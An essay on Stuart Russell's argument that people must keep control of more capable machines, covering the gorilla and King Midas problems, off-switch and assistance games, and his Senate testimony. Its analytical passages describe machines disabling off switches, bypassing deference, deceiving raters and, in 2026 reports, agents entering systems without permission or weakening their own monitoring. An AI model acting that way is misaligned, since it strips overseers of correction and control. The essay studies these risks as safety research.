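# Stuart Russell's argument that humans must keep control of machines more capable than themselves

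## The gorilla problem and the argument of Human Compatible (2019)

Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people should not build machines more capable than themselves unless they can keep permanent control of them. He makes the case most fully in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), a book for general readers. Russell is criticising his own field, whose standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, he wrote with Peter Norvig. The publisher of *Human Compatible* says more than 1,300 universities use the textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, closed with a section on what would follow if AI research succeeded, but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had come to think this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he later founded a research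 centre at Berkeley to work on it.

Success here means general-purpose AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can quickly learn to do any task people can do, at their level or above. A superintelligent machine would make much better decisions than people across nearly all tasks. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) does not expect a single moment at which machines overtake humans, because machine abilities are so uneven. For example, a search engine has excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He thinks that by the time one system has the full range of human abilities, its speed and memory will already have put it far ahead of people in many of them.

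### Turing, Butler and the standard model

The worry is older than the field of AI. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the Erewhonians have outlawed machinery after a civil war. The winning side had argued that people were creating their own successors, and that human bondage would arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Their opponents' one serious reply was that machines are only extra limbs of the human body. Russell thinks Butler was ambivalent, since he mocks the Erewhonians for letting a philosopher talk them out of their machines but then shows them living rather well without them. In a radio talk, also in 1951, Turing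 suggested that people might keep control by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he did not put much faith in this remedy.

Neither writer explained how greater intelligence in a machine would turn into control over people. Russell's explanation begins with the way engineers build AI, which he calls the standard model. People give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds a way to achieve it. In this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A route-finding program, for example, takes a goal and a quantity to minimise, such as distance, and searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, takes a numerical reward and learns the behaviour with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the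 reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Control theory, statistics and economics have the same structure. The objective comes from outside, and the mathematics does not allow for the possibility that it is mistaken.

### From gorillas to machines

*Human Compatible* recounts that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. In the second half of the book, he tries to show that they can.

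In *If We Succeed* Russell compresses the reasoning into one sentence. Written out in steps, and with the role of objectives made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People are building machines that will be more intelligent than humans.
3. Where one party is far more intelligent than another, the weaker party's future depends on the stronger party's objectives.
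4. Humans will therefore lose control of their future unless the design of the machines prevents it.

The fate of the gorillas is evidence that intelligence brings power, and that a less intelligent species depends on what the more intelligent one chooses to do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who would welcome machine successors, relies on the same link between intelligence and power. Russell told the physicist Sean Carroll, in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), that it is hard to find examples in nature of a less powerful species having power over a more powerful one. However, all of this evidence comes from evolved animals that compete for land and food.

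The gorilla comparison leaves open whether machines will overtake people. On that question, Russell points to the money and talent flowing into AI. In 2020 he thought that about half a dozen major breakthroughs were still missing, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to making them. He also tells a cautionary story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell nevertheless told Carroll in 2020 that he expected human-level AI towards the end of the century, which was later than most of his colleagues expected and looks cautious given the progress since.

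People will write the machines' objectives, but gorillas never gave humans any. The analogy therefore cannot explain why the machines' objectives would conflict with human interests, or why people could not correct them if they did. Russell answers these questions with two further arguments.

### King Midas and the coffee robot

The King Midas problem is the harm done when a machine achieves exactly the objective people gave it and the objective was wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved when his wish was granted. Russell takes the point from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who by 1960 had concluded that people cannot define their true purposes completely and correctly. Until then, the consequences had been small because machines were limited in what they could do.

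Russell gives lurid examples of what less limited machines might do. A superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Another, asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans, finds a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. His example of a self-driving car is more modest but supports the argument better. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible will drive at 180 miles an hour. If the speed limit is added to its objective, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through traffic. With enough further terms, it ends up driving roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Adding terms works for cars because their effects are local and engineers can find the omissions in simulators and on test drives. Engineers have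 no simulator for a system that acts on the whole world, and they would not get a second attempt.

Turing suggested switching the machine off when it goes wrong. Russell replies that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, being switched off on the way would make it fail, so a sufficiently capable robot will plan to disable its off switch. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something a machine seeks because it helps with almost any objective. Money, computing power and knowledge are others.

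In an online exchange in 2019, Russell presented this as a toy decision problem. The robot gets reward only for the coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − p and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot's best plan is to press the button however small p is. This assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If delay or the risk that other people respond reduces the value of pressing it by c, the robot gains from pressing only when c is smaller than p.

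The Midas and coffee robot arguments supply reasons for concern that the gorilla comparison lacks. The Midas argument gives a reason to expect that a machine's objective will be wrong, and the coffee robot argument gives a reason to expect the machine to resist when people try to change it. Neither argument assumes consciousness or malice. Russell writes that there is "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness" that generates its own goals, since the dangerous objectives are the ones people put in. The robot in the toy problem disables the human because that plan scores higher, without hating the human or fearing death. Both arguments depend on the machine having a fixed objective, which Russell's proposed alternative, the assistance game, removes. In that game, the machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing them for certain, which gives it a reason to let the person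 switch it off.

### Why the book did not ask for a ban

Russell accepts that if the gorilla comparison were all one had to go on, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of general-purpose, human-level AI. But he thinks a ban would not work, and concludes that if it is the only solution, the gorilla problem "isn't going to be solved". One obstacle is the economic value of human-level AI, which *Human Compatible* puts at thousands of trillions of dollars. Russell later showed a calculation in which bringing everyone on Earth up to a living standard that is respectable in a rich country would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra income is worth $13.5 quadrillion today. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because progress happens largely on whiteboards around the world, nobody knows in advance which equations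 to prohibit, and work on harmless tools for game playing or medical diagnosis often produces general-purpose techniques.

That is a judgement about feasibility, and he also admits that, as a researcher, he recoils at being told what he may think about. He later joined calls to halt part of this research.

### Does the analogy hold?

Gorillas did not design humans and had no say in what humans would want, whereas engineers decide what a machine is for. Russell partly concedes this objection when he calls the gorillas' ancestors accidental creators, and early in the book he remarks that AI, unlike an alien invasion, is something "over which we have some say". The objection means that we cannot infer our fate directly from the gorillas', but it does not refute the conditional claim that humans lose control unless the design prevents it. The dispute is then about how hard that design is, and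 most of Russell's critics think it is easier than he does.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not by itself create an urge to dominate. They wrote that the two go together in humans because natural selection among violent primates rewarded both. They gave orangutans as a counterexample, since orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone. In their view, AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

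Russell answered this with his toy coffee problem, which produces self-preservation without any instinct. Zador replied that real robots would face retaliation, and that a machine powerful enough to withstand it could put a force field around its off-switch. The point about retaliation is sound and means that c may exceed p, but it is less reassuring as machines grow more capable, because capability lowers c. Russell responded to the force field example by observing that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid.

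LeCun argued instead that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that people can rewrite the objective when side effects appear, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that Facebook's system was not very intelligent, yet it reached billions of people, and its makers had given it the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook. The objective was wrong, and people could correct it because the algorithm had no capacity to oppose the change. They disagree about whether people could still correct a system able to foresee the correction. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), compares hoping to switch off such a system to hoping to beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". LeCun also argued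 that AI systems in 2019 did not pursue objectives on their own in the real world. That defence is much weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and act over long tasks.

In the Future of Life Institute conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that complex systems need not seek their own survival. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. These examples rebut only a careless version of the coffee argument, since the careful version treats survival as an instrumental goal only where it helps with the objective. The phone does not plan, and the bee's death serves the colony, as evolution shaped it to do. Pinker's better argument was that the disaster stories are self-refuting. Carmakers install brakes and catalytic converters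 as well as engines, and a machine that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be stupid.

Russell answered that the number of goals does not matter. An objective with many terms still amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, yet people would be upset if a machine changed it. An optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme if that improves the score on what the list contains. Russell did not expect testing to catch the omissions either. Intel, for example, tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. But in the same 2020 conversation, he said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed either by strict limits on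 development or by a way of making the machines provably safe. He was describing a failure that would follow if engineers kept to the standard model, and he expected them to change course.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the dangerous machine is a coherent idea. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) argues that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity to fix the climate would lack common sense, and that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. In her view, a machine's objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it lived in human society, and nobody would "insert" them. Russell told Carroll that he saw no "magic connection" between skill at making decisions and benefit to humans. Antarctic krill far outnumber people, and he asked why an intelligent machine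 would not devote itself to krill instead.

The krill reply is a little hasty, because Mitchell's machine would develop among people. Russell gives a better reply in his 2019 article, where he is answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He writes that a machine may fully understand that its plan causes problems for humans and still not count them as problems, because its objective omits them. A machine with the common sense to know what people mean does not thereby have a motive to act on it. Mitchell does not argue in her essay that it must have one, and she says she cannot prove her wider view of intelligence.

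In February 2021, Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated the motion that the pursuit of true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", as reported in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, suggests that they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the capacity to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to good sense and helpfulness. If that is right, Mitchell's definition determines whether a machine with the capacity Russell described should be called intelligent, but not whether someone could build one.

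Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different challenge, to the first premise, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and that the concept of superintelligence is not coherent once one separates what a system can do from the power it has. In a commentary on the essay, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that greater capability leads to greater power, whereas the usual view does and asks only how to avoid losing control. They look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. People can audit a system, monitor it, fit it with circuit breakers and give it no more access than its task requires.

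Russell's own Facebook example lends Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since a system with little intelligence had great power because the platform connected it to billions of users. Russell could reply that gorillas lack tools largely because they lack the intelligence to invent them, and that a machine able to persuade people or write software could acquire access that nobody meant to give it. He could also point to his estimate of the economic prize. Machines will earn those quadrillions by running factories and building railways, so there will be pressure to give them power even if cautious institutions would prefer not to. Narayanan and Kapoor have still found a real gap in the argument. The gorilla comparison implies that intelligence leads automatically to power, but a machine's power depends on a long series of human decisions about access.

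In 2026, AI companies published accounts of agents that entered systems without permission, or weakened the monitoring of their own work, while carrying out assigned tasks. These incidents fit Russell's claim that a system can come into conflict with human oversight without any built-in drive to dominate. They do not establish that the agents sought survival or power as a lasting aim, or that people had lost the ability to stop them.

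## Russell's design for machines that accept being switched off

Russell thinks people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves if engineers give up the standard model. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) conceded that if one asks how people could hold power forever over something more powerful, the answer seems to be that they can't. He therefore asks instead whether there is a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with, however well a machine solved it. A fixed objective fails this test because of the King Midas problem.

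His answer in *Human Compatible* is a set of three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, later restated for a volume on technology and human values. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the machine's ultimate evidence about them.

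"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about in how the future goes. "Behaviour" is just as broad, and in *If We Succeed* Russell counts commands, requests, inaction and even social structures as evidence of what people prefer.

The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, is the unusual one. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective. They had a mathematical justification, because a machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as before. This justification fails once the machine can gather evidence about its objective while it runs, such as a person reaching for the off switch.

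### The assistance game

The mathematics is older than the book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Russell co-wrote, defined what he now calls an assistance game. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out from someone's behaviour what reward that person is pursuing. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". It should want the person to have coffee. The game achieves this by giving both players the person's reward:

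1. Chance selects a starting state of the world, s, and a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. Both players know how likely each possibility is.
2. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
3. At each step, both players see the state and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
4. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
5. The world moves to a new state, the robot revises its probabilities for θ in light of what the human did, and the players act again.

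The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because the two players share a payoff, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody has programmed either of them to do so.

The paper illustrates this kind of teaching with a person who wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If the robot began with all values of θ equally likely and assumed the person was choosing as if alone, it would infer only that θ was above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a sign of near-indifference,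 it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to Turing's remedy of turning off the power. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

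*Human Compatible* gives a numerical example in which an AI assistant is considering whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. The assistant believes that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits for her decision, she allows the booking only when its value is positive. That happens with probability 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once because she prevents the bad bookings, which have probability 0.4 and an average value of −20.

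The assistant does better by leaving the switch alone, and it needs no special instruction to do so. The paper proves more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The argument depends on the person's choice carrying information about whether the action is good. A machine has no reason to welcome a power cut caused by lightning, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the machine's plan is bad.

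The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. In the table, the average value of the booking stays at 10 while the range around it narrows. The last column shows the owner's error rate above which the machine does better to act without her, assuming she is equally likely to make the wrong choice whatever is at stake.

| Machine's belief about the value | Act at once | Let the person decide | Highest tolerable error rate |
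|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, if the person errs with probability e, waiting is worth 18 − 26e, which is less than 10 when e exceeds 8/26. In the last row, the machine is sure that the booking is good, so it gains nothing by asking and loses if she errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch.

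Engineers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine far more uncertain than the evidence warrants keeps asking and gets little done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Errors and deference that runs out

The theorem assumes that the machine's account of what people might want contains no mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes small games in which this assumption fails. In one, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the machine score the −50 case as +54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because even its lower estimate for that action, 2, is higher than the safe action's 1. The −50 outcome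 therefore occurs in 5 per cent of games. The average loss from it, 2.5 per game, is more than the person can win in any game.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the machine uses the same faulty code to evaluate the shutdown command. When Carey hard-coded obedience to that command, the person could again benefit, with an expected payoff of 0.9. That benefit disappeared once the machine could avoid the situations in which the switch worked. A wrong prior, meaning wrong starting probabilities for what people want, would do the same damage as the sign error. If the machine assigns zero probability to what people actually want, no amount of evidence will change that.

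This objection is serious because people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and thinks it could fit within Russell's framework. Russell states that his own results depend on the prior meeting certain assumptions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and a colleague offer a partial remedy. They found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras. They advise designers to give the machine a richer model than it seems to need and to err on the side of obedience. This guards against forgotten preferences but would not catch a sign error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that both players know the prior, so where a sound prior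 would come from is still an open question.

A second objection, called "fully updated deference", comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection is that a machine which defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. The table shows this happening for a single decision. Milli and colleagues also found it in simulation, where the robot's obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were actually best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch without waiting for the person to teach it, study those sources and then decide for itself.

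One reply is that a machine which has correctly learned what people want has no reason to act against them. If they value being able to switch it off, that preference counts too. The switch is also still useful, because the person may know some fact about the world that the machine lacks. The objection is therefore serious when the machine has finished learning and got the answer wrong, which is Carey's problem again. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes that people's safety depends on what the machine has learned once it stops learning, whereas Russell wants people to keep power permanently.

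The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is least plausible for the machines that worry Russell most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

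If the assistant always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then knows that a request means modern code, and the average rises to 7/4. So an assistant whose only aim is the person's payoff sometimes bypasses the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational.

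Obvious fixes can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which this happened when the person got more information or the assistant could send one more message. They also proved that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. This strengthens the worry about fully updated deference, because a superintelligent machine would know far more about the world than people do, and people's own preferences might be the last thing they knew that it didn't. Deferring less raises the person's payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues still find it worrying because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about.

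### Changing and conflicting preferences

It is hard to infer even one person's preferences from their behaviour. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the move was rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose, so the machine needs a model of how people make mistakes.

Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. He worries more about a machine that gradually changes what people want so that their wants are easier to satisfy. The first principle does not rule this out by itself, because a machine could satisfy the preferences people end up with very well by making those preferences modest. Russell treats this as an open problem, and in his 2024 talk he called it one of the major philosophical ones.

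A machine that serves many people must also weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell lists several difficulties, including how to compare the strength of two people's preferences and what to do about people who want others to suffer. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-authored, points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, so people may have reason to mislead the machine about what they want. The paper studies a game in which people first act for themselves and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. To mislead the robot, people must choose something worse for themselves in the first stage, which reduces the temptation to do it but doesn't settle how much weight each person's preferences should get.

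### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), again co-written by Russell, uses the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

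A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, but they warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from acting. AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward. It uses a neural network to predict the hidden plan and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, to choose actions based on those predictions. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of the standard method, and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

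Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with people, who each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, a method that resembles one stage of chatbot training. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant removed a misplaced block or two, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced blocks.

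That is good evidence that the method can work with an enormous number of goals, and that a machine uncertain about the goal can learn from correction. It is much weaker evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. Its prior was also close to correct, since the researchers drew the test houses from the same collection as the training houses.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, guarantee roughly 63 per cent of the reward of the best joint strategy in hindsight, but only if the person follows an algorithm too. In his 2024 talk, when the Minecraft work was already under way, Russell said that his side was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT or Gemini and buy an assistance-game system instead. He said that was "still some distance away". Laidlaw and colleagues outline how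 to train a language model in an assistance game, with a second model playing the user and a third judging whether the user's task was done, but they leave this to future work.

### Why language models fit the design badly

A large language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. In his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Russell described this as learning to imitate human behaviour, with each word as a decision. People choose their words to pursue goals such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A system that imitates those choices well may acquire those goals too, much as it acquires separate languages from mixed text. Something in a conversation could then activate one of these goals, and the model would choose its words to achieve it.

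His example is "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it returned to the subject whenever he tried to change it. Wanting to marry someone is an ordinary goal for a human, but Russell calls it a deviant one for a machine. The first principle requires a machine to help people achieve their goals. A machine that imitates people may instead pursue those goals for itself, like the robot that wants coffee.

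Russell presented this as a possibility because he thinks nobody can find out what objectives these models have. Sydney's behaviour fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the model continued a love scene the way such scenes usually go and had no aim beyond the conversation.

After the imitation stage, developers train models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this does not produce the machine Russell wants either. A model can earn a high rating by fooling the rater, and ratings of single answers give it little reason to remain uncertain about the user's goal or to ask about it. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the person actually wants, so it gains nothing from a deception that leaves the person worse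 off.

### A machine without self-interest

Russell compares the assistance game to an employer's problem of getting an employee to work in the employer's interest, except that "the robot has no interests of its own". In his 2024 talk he described such machines as "happy to be switched off" in the extreme case. The first principle implies that the machine values its own survival only so far as surviving serves what people want.

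Suppose the assistant in the hotel example also valued its own continued operation at some amount v, on the same scale as the booking. Acting at once would then be worth 10 + v. Waiting would be worth 18 + 0.6v, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the owner switches it off. If v were more than 20, the assistant would do better to bypass her, even though it was still uncertain about what she wanted and she never made a mistake.

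By the same reasoning, if a machine of this kind could suffer, its suffering would affect its decisions only to the extent that people cared about it. The mathematics does not address whether it would be fair to build a machine on those terms.

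## Keeping power permanently: the Reith Lectures, the Senate and after, 2021 to 2026

Russell asks how people can keep power, permanently, over machines that become more powerful than they are. Until 2021 he put this question mainly to readers of his book and to other researchers. That autumn he took it to a much larger audience as the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. His Berkeley centre, CHAI, announced his theme in *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021): on the field's present path, people will have less and less control over AI while it affects their lives more and more.

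Russell gave the first lecture, the BBC's *The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021), at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The title echoes a 2014 article he wrote with the physicist Stephen Hawking, which warned that the event "might also be the last". Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a review by someone who was in the audience, quotes his remark that by putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose". The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* includes his domestic version of the King Midas problem, in which a household robot that has to feed the children finds nothing in the fridge and notices the cat, without knowing that the cat's sentimental value far exceeds its nutritional value.

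UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) describes the fourth lecture, in Newcastle, as dealing with human control over increasingly capable systems. Russell presented his three principles for machines that are uncertain what people want, and suggested that menus, market research and democracy already work in a similar way. A restaurant prints a menu because the cook doesn't know what each customer would like. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary of the series, he thought businesses would have a financial interest in following the principles, since a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. But companies also gain by being first to market, so he wanted codes of conduct as well, and within two years he was asking the US Senate for laws.

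### The size of the prize

Prospect's reviewer asked why anyone would want a single machine that could build bridges, run an election and teach a child to read. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that people really want tools from AI.

Russell answers that the economic value lies in generality. In *If We Succeed*, he imagines everyone having an entire organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal, with no need for large numbers of specialists and layers of subcontractors. He estimates the value at $13.5 quadrillion, assuming no revolutionary inventions, only machines that apply existing technology more widely. The estimate sets a respectable living standard at the 88th percentile in the United States, and bringing everyone up to it would raise world output almost tenfold. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, but the $13.5 quadrillion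 figure assumes that this one happens at once. If it takes ten years, the value falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty, to $6.8 quadrillion.

This is an estimate of the benefit to everyone on Earth, not of the profit an investor could expect. Competition would pass much of the gain to customers, and Russell expects land and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. Still, a company that captured a thousandth of the total would gain $13.5 trillion. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that a trillion dollars for a future generation of data centres sounds like a lot of money, "but it's not". He concludes that the incentive grows as the goal gets closer, which makes it harder to stop or change direction later.

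### What it means to have power, and how people might give it away

In the 2022 essay, Russell also defines power within the standard model as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others".

Under this demanding definition, someone may get everything they want without having power, though Russell does not draw this consequence. Gorillas in a well-run reserve may live very well, but they do because the people in charge wish it. To have power, the gorillas would have to go on living well even if those people changed their minds.

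People could also hand over their power by choice. Russell calls the result enfeeblement, the gradual loss of human skill and self-direction as machines take over running civilisation. His example is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and depend on a vast machine for everything, until it breaks down and nobody can repair it. The Reith Lectures also covered an economic route to this future. As AI takes over routine work, some economists favour a universal basic income, but others object that it would leave people with nothing to strive for. The BBC's account compares the outcome to the animated film *Wall-E*, where robots do all the work and the humans have grown lazy. Russell hopes people will find work in caring for and teaching one another, provided these professions aim at personal growth and do not create dependence.

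A well-designed machine might recognise the danger of enfeeblement and stand back so that people have to exert themselves. But Russell points out that exertion is tiring, so people may design machines that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be", which he calls a very slippery slope.

Enfeeblement could happen even if Russell's technical design worked perfectly, because machines could cause it by doing only what people asked. That also makes it hard to regulate, since there is no obvious point at which an official should intervene. Russell told the Senate that enfeeblement was crucially important but set it aside as not directly related to the hearing, and his proposals there do not address it.

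### The Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023 Russell appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he said that his research over the previous decade had been about one question: "how do we maintain power, forever", over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us? He compared Turing's 1951 warning to an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival in 50 years, and said that humanity had sent an out-of-office reply and only now read the message.

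Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, and that there was no accepted safe design the law could require, as there is for standard nuclear power plants. He wrote that if existing methods of correcting language models after training were reactors, they would leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently.

He therefore proposed rules that do not depend on a complete definition of safety. Governments would license developers and register their hardware, their systems and possibly their large training runs. He argued that this need not be onerous, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year, though each needs about ten permits. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons, its provider would have to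 withdraw it from the market immediately and might also pay a fine. Providers would also need a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if, for example, they detected the system replicating.

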